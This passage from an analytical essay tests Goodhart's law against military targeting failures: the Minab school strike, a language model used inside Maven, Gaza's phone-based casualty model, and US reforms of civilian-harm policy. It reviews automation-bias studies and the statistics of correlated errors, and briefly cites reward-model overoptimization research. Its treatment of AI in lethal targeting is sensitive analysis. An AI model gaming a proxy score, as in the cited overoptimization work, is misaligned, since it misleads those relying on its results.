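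The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, so there is no support for the claim that an AI system mistook a school for a naval base. But Albergotti goes too far in clearing the software. How carefully people check a target depends partly on what they believe other people or software have already checked. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. That suggests the software could have run such checks but was not doing so in February.

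Accounts also differ on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used inside Maven. Albergotti describes it as summarising documents and says language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both may describe the same work, if ranking or summarising a record counts as suggesting a target. Neither account shows whether Claude handled the Minab record. If it did, it would have had the same wrong label as everyone else.

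In September a United Nations fact-finding mission went further than the leaks from the inquiry and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not missed the base next door, according to World Socialist Web Site's *UN report finds “reasonable grounds” for US war crimes in missile strike* (2026). The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found the United States struck while "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object. The mission considered this reckless and grounds for calling the attack a war crime.

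Awareness of a substantial risk is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' high confidence in the label. Both could be true if commanders trusted this record but knew that their files in general were old and that they had not checked them. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had to assess what commanders knew without hearing from them. Human Rights Watch concluded more modestly in March that the findings of the military's own investigation ruled out a "blameless mistake".

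The UN report also says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it well enough. The published leaks from the inquiry don't mention a commander. If the UN report is right, the old label may have mattered mainly because it made the tip believable, since a commander is more likely to be at a naval base than at a primary school.

None of this was settled by late 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay the report until after the midterms. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, although other officials had for months described it as nearly complete. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic,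 still listed the causes of the strike as undisclosed. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing broad investigations of the war, according to Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six*.

### Is an outdated label a Goodhart effect?

The label became wrong because Iranians built a wall and ran a school behind it. American targeting did not cause that change, and the record would have been just as wrong if nobody had used it, so Garrabrant's test rules out a causal Goodhart effect. There is no sign that anyone kept the label wrong on purpose. The journalist who doubted the casualty figures told Fox News that Iran had used the children as shields, but that could protect the base only if the attacker knew the building was a school.

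An extremal effect is a closer match, because the label was reliable in one period and the force used it in another without checking whether it still held, as it might with a criterion taken from one country to another. But the conditions changed because time passed, not because of selection pressure. The error also existed before anyone acted on it, which fits the regressional category. The objection that regressional errors aren't really Goodhart effects is stronger here, because the site did not need an unusually high score to get onto the list.

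Planners used an outdated record, and people and software applied a rule to it literally. The rule was to attack certain Revolutionary Guard facilities, and it would have spared the school if the record had been correct.

Goodhart's law may apply more to the number of targets. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and the force struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A force that judges itself by the number of targets it strikes has a reason to keep a doubtful target on the list and little reason to spend time investigating it. However, the officials described time pressure, not rewards for a high count, and the evidence is insufficient to say that anyone at Central Command was trying to maximize the count.

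### What human reviewers add

Militaries often answer worries about targeting software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Having a person decide helps only if that person has information or judgement that the software lacks and is willing to use it.

Holbrook and colleagues tested that willingness in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, people briefly saw a series of aerial images marked as enemies or allies. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it as enemy or ally, and heard a second opinion from a robot or other AI agent before choosing whether to fire a missile. The AI's opinion was random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other.

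The participants were not military professionals, and they had little to rely on except a fleeting memory. Deferring to a second opinion is sensible in that position if the adviser is competent. The result shows how easily uncertain people defer to a machine, but we can't use it to predict how often a trained analyst with an hour to read a file would do the same. An Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suspects, which is closer to the experiment's conditions than to the analyst's.

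Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people's reliance on AI varied with how much they knew about it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Training might therefore help reviewers, but a short course could leave them with just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much.

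People can also ignore a correct warning when no machine is advising them. On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province for several hours because a US special forces team nearby feared an attack. Video analysts in Florida reported at least one child in the convoy. The crew doubted it, and one member complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. In later messages, the children were described as adolescents, and the crew agreed that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous as a man.

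Helicopters then attacked the convoy. By the American count they killed 15 or 16 men, while village elders said 23 people died, including boys aged three and four. The Army's investigation blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the drone crew, among other failures.

The analysts in Florida correctly supplied the missing judgement, but it didn't stop the attack because the crew already believed they were watching fighters and wanted more proof that children were present than that guns were. At Minab, most reviewers seem never to have received the warning, because it was in another computer system. More reviewers would probably have helped little in either case. The Uruzgan attack should have been subject to a rule that a report of children stops an attack until someone has shown the report to be wrong. The Minab reviewers needed a source other than the database.

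Independent reviews can catch far more mistakes than repeated reviews of the same record. Suppose six people review each target, and each would catch half of the mistakes. If they work independently, only about 1.6 percent of the mistakes get past all six. If five of them read the same record and trust it, and only the sixth looks at new images, half get through, although an organisation chart would still show six reviews.

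### One mistake across thousands of targets

Mistaken strikes don't average out over a large campaign the way high and low estimates can, because destroying a real barracks doesn't undo an attack on a school. If only one record in 200 were as outdated as Minab's, a campaign that hit 13,000 targets, the number the Pentagon reported for the first weeks of the Iran war, would include 65 such mistakes.

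What a large number of targets can do is make the share of mistakes predictable, and a shared error removes even that benefit. Suppose each of n targets has a chance p of being wrong, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two of them. Then

variance of the share wrong = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance approaches zero as n grows. Otherwise, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many targets there are. The table shows the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, for p = 2 percent.

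| Number of targets | Standard deviation if errors are independent | Standard deviation if ρ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 percentage points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 13,000 | 0.1 points | 4.4 points |

If errors are independent, a commander who attacks 1,000 targets can expect about 20 mistakes and be fairly sure of making fewer than 100. If they are correlated, the average is still 20, but most campaigns might have very few mistakes while an occasional one has far more. A good record in earlier campaigns would then be poor evidence that the next will go well.

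Targets drawn from the same source share its errors. A database that nobody has updated since 2019 is wrong about every site that changed after 2019, and a program with a bad rule applies it to every case. Analysts who work separately also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones unless they all rely on that database. Speed makes shared errors more harmful. A force that attacks ten targets a day may discover the problem after the first bad strike and check the rest of its list, but one that attacks 1,000 in a day will probably have attacked its whole list before it discovers the problem.

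An advantage of shared errors is that finding one can lead to many others. A planner who had discovered the Minab mistake in advance could have searched for every site whose latest images were equally old. A random check would have been a practical way to find such a mistake before the first missile was launched. If 2 percent of the targets were wrong, analysts who compared 150 of them, chosen at random, with new satellite images would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, provided they recognised any they saw.

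## Whether these failures are misspecification

Calling a targeting criterion misspecified means claiming that it differed from what commanders wanted. If they wanted the results they got, the criterion worked as intended, no matter how many civilians died.

### Civilian deaths that commanders accepted

This is the simplest argument against treating military failures as Goodhart effects. It has three premises:

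1. A proxy fails only relative to a goal.
2. The goal that matters is the one the force really has, which may differ from what the law requires or what a spokesman announces.
3. Some forces knowingly accepted the deaths that outsiders call failures.

If all three are true, those deaths came from a choice and not from a bad proxy.

Israel's rules for bombing Gaza are good evidence for the third premise. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, even when the target was a lowest-ranking fighter. In earlier Gaza wars, officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian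 deaths. The limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more. An order on the evening of 8 October let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and the leadership removed that cap two days later.

Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, was a target under both sets of rules. In 2014 the military phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof before it bombed his house, and nobody died. In October 2023 it gave no warning, and the bomb killed him and 20 members of his extended family. The military had identified him correctly both times, but in 2023 it was willing to risk killing more people around him.

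The military told the Times that its rules had changed but that its methods "adhere to the rules of law". It cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels, and fighters who hide among civilians. Ynetnews relayed a senior officer's explanation that Israel let lower ranks approve strikes because it had to carry out thousands of them quickly while also fearing an invasion by Hezbollah. The military and the officer were both giving reasons for a deliberate decision. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* also cites an Israeli spokesman's statement that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

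The argument holds for deaths within the limit, but officers applied the limit to a proxy. They could rarely count the people in a building, so they often used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. They then assumed that a building's residents had fled at the same rate as everyone else in the sector.

On 16 November 2023 the military struck a house on the edge of Gaza City in what it said was an attempt to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If phone use had suggested that a quarter of the neighbourhood's residents remained, the model would have estimated that four people were in the house. Two surviving brothers said 52 people were sheltering there. They counted at least 42 dead, and a commander's acceptance of 20 deaths does not imply acceptance of that many.

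A limit on estimated deaths also tends to let through the strikes whose death tolls are most underestimated. A house with 52 people in it passes a limit of 20 only if the model misses most of them. This is a regressional Goodhart effect, and it occurs even if 20 is exactly the limit the commander wants.

### Whether the force corrected its mistakes

One way to tell a mistake from a choice is to check whether those in charge corrected the criterion once they knew about its errors, since people who wanted a different result would have a reason to fix it.

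On this test, Israel's record is mixed. From November 2023 American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the phone model was producing badly wrong estimates. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians. According to internal assessments that Kingsley cites, little or nothing happened for at least several weeks. The military did tighten the limit itself, requiring officers from 5 November to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late January they needed it for nearly all such strikes. But the military was also facing a global outcry and conserving ammunition, so the change doesn't show that its leaders had come to see the original limit as an error.

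By December 2024 the military was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, after a drone strike killed foreign aid workers, and had charged nobody. It has since opened criminal investigations into other killings but decided not to open one into the strikes on the aid workers, according to PBS News' *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*.

A force can evade the test by avoiding knowledge of its errors. Eleven officers told the Times that reviews after a strike rarely tried to count the civilians killed, which made it almost impossible to judge the model. An investigator should therefore also ask whether the force looked for errors. Failing the test doesn't prove indifference. The American analysts who reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the database presumably wanted it to be accurate.

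Misspecification is a more plausible explanation in Colombia, where the government changed the reward rules and dismissed senior officers in 2008, though only after the press had exposed the killings. American officials discussed the allegations about Speedy Express and ordered no investigation, which makes it hard to maintain that the body count was a proxy for something they cared about more.

### Who counts as a lawful target

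Even if a force sincerely wants to strike only lawful targets, people disagree about who those are, and nobody can measure how well a proxy tracks an undefined goal.

The Israeli order of 7 October counted money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds as military targets. In mid-November the air force tried to kill one who had ties to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. If he was a lawful target, as he could be under the American theory of "war-sustaining activities", the air force missed him because its information was old. But the ICRC's guidance generally treats financiers as civilians, which would mean he was not a lawful target in the first place.

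Dorsey and Moffett, writing for the Lieber Institute, have a less charitable explanation for such disputes, which they call "warification". Parties to a conflict interpret the law under pressure until more people and places count as targets. They also argue that states now decide how much civilian harm is acceptable before taking the slower precautions that the law puts first. If they are right, some forces are adjusting the goal to fit whatever their criteria produce, and the share of targets counted as correct will rise even though the signs used to identify them are no better.

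How many people a target list gets wrong depends partly on who counts as a lawful target. In a hypothetical list of 100 people, 60 are fighters, 25 handle money for an armed group, and 15 have no role in it. The list is 60 percent correct if the financiers are civilians and 85 percent correct if they are not, but the 15 are on it by mistake under either definition. The victims in Kabul and Minab were like those 15, since no serious reading of the law makes an aid worker or a schoolchild a target because of a loaded car or an old database entry. In the boat strikes, however, the dispute over who is a lawful target covers almost everyone the force has killed.

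A strike can also be lawful and achieve nothing. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in Afghanistan in 2009, had previously led the American special operations units that hunted insurgent leaders. One of his former advisers wrote in The Daily Beast's *The Price of Protecting Civilians* that by 2006 those units were killing the enemy as fast as they could without making a difference. McChrystal warned against "winning tactical victories but suffering strategic defeats" in remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2009).

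Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, argue that how much civilian deaths hurt a military campaign depends on the kind of war. In a conventional war between states, they write, civilian deaths do little to stop an army from taking ground. In a counterinsurgency, the army needs civilians to tell it where insurgents have planted bombs. The same strike could therefore serve a force's military goal in one war and damage it in another, even though the law is the same in both. The idea of a failed proxy can still be useful, but anyone who says that a criterion failed has to say which goal it failed to serve.

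### Missing true scores

In the chatbot experiments by Gao and colleagues, the "gold" model supplied a true score, so they could plot how that score changed as the pressure rose. Nobody has a similar curve for targeting, because it would require knowing the true share of lawful targets at several levels of pressure. The claim that pressure made a target list worse usually rests on comparing counts that different people made with different amounts of effort.

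The labels used to train a system can have the same defect. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes researchers who looked for the best predictors of a stroke in medical records. These included accidental injuries and colonoscopies, which don't cause strokes. The records showed only strokes that had been diagnosed, so the model had largely learned to find people who go to the doctor. A system trained on an army's labels could likewise learn whom the army tends to suspect, and would then score well when tested against more of those labels.

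Official counts of civilian deaths raise similar doubts. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that three strikes in Yemen caused all 153 deaths the Pentagon acknowledged for 2025. The military visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses. Airwars put the toll of the same campaign at 258 or more, and the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents. The Pentagon's total also excludes about 120 people killed in boat strikes that year. Counting them as civilians would raise it to about 273, so the dispute about who is a lawful target also affects the count.

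In May 2026 the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon had stopped funding a database that could have helped.

Still, people can detect a bad proxy without knowing the truth in every case. Thomas and Uminsky cite a study of English hospitals with a target for emergency waiting times. Official figures showed that 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69 percent said they were. Neither number is certain, but a gap of 21 points is a good reason to distrust the official one. The Colombian court's review of 796 reported combat deaths was a more thorough check of the same kind.

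The difference from the laboratory is also one of degree, since the gold model was only a stand-in for human judgement. The objection still limits what anyone can claim. Investigators have sometimes measured how often a sign or report was wrong, but they have hardly ever measured whether errors increased as commanders pushed harder, which is the effect Goodhart's law describes.

### Events that fit several effects

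The phone model in Gaza shows how badly the four effects can overlap. Signals from phone masts locate a handset only roughly, so the model had some error from the start. It also made no allowance for people crowding together in wartime, which is an extremal effect. The war had emptied whole neighbourhoods, driven families into shared houses and cut the power and phone networks, so fewer working phones no longer meant fewer people. To the extent that Israel's own attacks and evacuation orders caused these changes, the effect was causal.

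The table applies the questions for sorting a case to seven examples.

| Case | Was the error there before the force acted? | Had the setting changed? | Did the force's own acts change the link? | Did someone exploit it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | Yes | No | No | No | Regressional |
| Khas Uruzgan raids | No | No | No | Probably, local rivals | Adversarial |
| Colombia's false positives | No | No | No | Yes, rewarded soldiers | Cobra effect |
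| Bombing of low-graded hamlets in Vietnam | Partly | No | Bombing added insurgents, but the grade stayed fairly accurate | No | Causal, awkwardly |
| Kabul car strike | Yes | Partly | Possibly | No | Mixed |
| Gaza phone model | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Mixed |
| Minab school | Yes | Only because time had passed | No | No | Poor fit |

The first three cases are easy to classify. In two of them, the Colombian soldiers and the Afghan informers had motives, and some of the soldiers later testified about theirs. These soldiers and informers are also the only people in the table who were looking for a way to exploit a rule. SKYNET is easy to classify because analysts tested it before anyone is known to have acted on its results.

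The Kabul case is harder to classify. The American withdrawal contributed to the collapse that changed how Ahmadi got his water. One could call that a causal effect, but only by reading the force's "own acts" broadly enough to include the end of a 20-year war.

Watching the Malaka house from a drone before the strike could have addressed all three faults. The air force analysts had asked for roughly that, and they didn't need the labels to think of it. The case therefore doesn't support the defense that overlap does no harm because three faults need three repairs, which here might be better phone locations, a survey of how many people now shared each house, and fresh checks as families moved. Krakovna's doubt about the value of connecting different maps of safety problems seems justified here.

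### Do the labels predict which remedies work?

The labels would be useful if they helped a force choose a remedy. More independent evidence should reduce noise, but it should help less when a familiar sign has a new meaning, and hardly at all when soldiers are padding a count. Thomas and Uminsky, who summarise the four effects, recommend the same remedies for all of them: using several metrics, adding qualitative accounts and involving the people affected.

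Nobody seems to have tested matched remedies against mismatched ones. The closest evidence comes from times when the United States or its allies tightened the rules for strikes.

#### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

Lewis found that rules NATO's force in Afghanistan introduced in 2005 and a directive it issued in 2007 did not reduce the incidents that killed many civilians, and that a rewritten directive in 2008 did little better. In July 2009 McChrystal issued another directive, telling leaders to limit air support against homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. He also changed the performance measure, writing, "We will not win based on the number of Taliban killed".

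Harm to civilians from international forces then fell by 20 percent in the first year, according to CNA's *Protecting Civilians in Gaza* (2023). *Afghanistan war*, an early commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, put the fall in deaths at nearly 30 percent. The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of harm.

Several things make the fall hard to interpret. Reliable counts began only in 2009, so there is little to compare it with. Training improved at the same time. McChrystal had also asked for 40,000 more troops, and more troops would normally mean more harm, so the directive may have reduced harm by more than the recorded fall. But limits on air strikes could not prevent shootings at checkpoints and by convoys, which later rose sharply and became the leading cause of civilian casualties from Western forces, according to a report quoted in Sojourners' *As Civilian Casualties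 Spike in Afghanistan, New Attempts to Reward 'Courageous Restraint'*.

Lewis also compared the directives with one another and found that guidance worked better when it addressed the factors that had contributed to past incidents. This is the best evidence here for diagnosing a failure before choosing a remedy, although the analysts made their diagnoses by studying incidents, without using Goodhart's law.

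*From Principle to Practice* offers a different explanation. It concludes that American forces seriously tried to reduce the harm from air strikes only when their doctrine emphasised winning the population's support, and that years of outside pressure had little immediate effect. On that account, the rules improved because the force's goal had changed.

#### Did restraint cost lives or effectiveness?

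Critics complained that the rules restricted troops too much in combat. Even according to the directive, restraint "entails risk to our troops". Lewis reported that the available data suggested no apparent harm to the mission and no rise in the force's own casualties.

Other research points to a benefit from avoiding civilian deaths. Felter and Shapiro report that in Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces killed civilians led to about two more insurgent attacks in the average district over the next two weeks. Tips from the public in the province fell by about 1.6 the following week. In Afghanistan, a NATO advisory team found that attacks stayed higher for 14 weeks after such incidents.

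In a 2010 talk reported by RFE/RL, Shapiro said that in Helmand province, avoiding ten average incidents of civilian harm meant six fewer attacks on American personnel and one fewer American casualty. This figure measures the benefit of not harming civilians but leaves out the harm from withholding air support from a unit under fire. Restraint therefore reduced American casualties overall only if avoiding those ten incidents caused less than one extra casualty. The critics' claim has little support in these data, but nobody has ruled it out for particular units, and the benefits of restraint might be much smaller in a conventional war.

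#### Near certainty

In May 2013, President Obama introduced a standard for strikes outside active war zones that required near-certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed.

This rule has no clean before-and-after comparison either. Drone strikes in Pakistan had been declining since 2010, so fewer deaths after 2013 could reflect fewer strikes. The standard also did not prevent the attack on the convoy at Radda seven months later. If Human Rights Watch was right about that convoy, the sorting helps explain why the standard failed there. Requiring more certainty reduces errors caused by noise, but analysts can be nearly certain and still misread a sign whose local meaning they don't know.

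After the United States lifted the standard in parts of Somalia in 2017, the number of strikes rose much more clearly than the danger each strike posed to civilians. The standard may have worked mainly by limiting the number of strikes, though Project Maven's arrival that year makes the comparison harder to interpret.

#### The 2022 plan and its reversal

The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan of August 2022 was the broadest of these reforms. It contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, including training, a shared database of incidents, and "red teams" to challenge assumptions about a target before a strike. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the end of September it had fully completed none. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not say who was responsible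 for each action until December 2024. Then officials proposed drastic cuts, and much of the work stopped before Hegseth announced any decision. The Joint Staff disputed several of these findings and said the department was still meeting its legal duties.

Hegseth considered the civilian protection programme "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality", according to officials quoted in ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). He asked the top commanders to choose between three cuts. Nine chose the mildest, which still removed 65 percent of the staff, and two rejected all three. Central Command argued that the programme made its forces "more lethal" and that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The commanders' opinion is more credible because they were contradicting their boss, although offices often defend their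 own staff. They don't seem to have given figures.

By the start of the war in Iran, the programme had shrunk from nearly 200 people to about two dozen. Its central office fell from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and lost its database of civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026).

The Pentagon's own counts of civilian deaths aren't enough to judge the plan or the cuts. The Pentagon counted nearly 500 civilians killed in 2017, one in 2023, two in 2024 and 153 in 2025. The low years followed the withdrawal from Afghanistan, so they can't be credited to the plan. The 2025 deaths all came from three strikes in April, two months after officials proposed the cuts. Red teams might have stopped one of those strikes, but three cases are too few to tell, and a fair comparison would also need the number of strikes in each year.

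In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed reviving the programme with 70 full-time staff. ProPublica reports that his memo mentions investigations, reports to Congress and payments to those harmed, all of which happen after a strike. That work could restore some of the missing records. Whether the new staff would also challenge targets before a strike depends on what the regional commands ask them to do.
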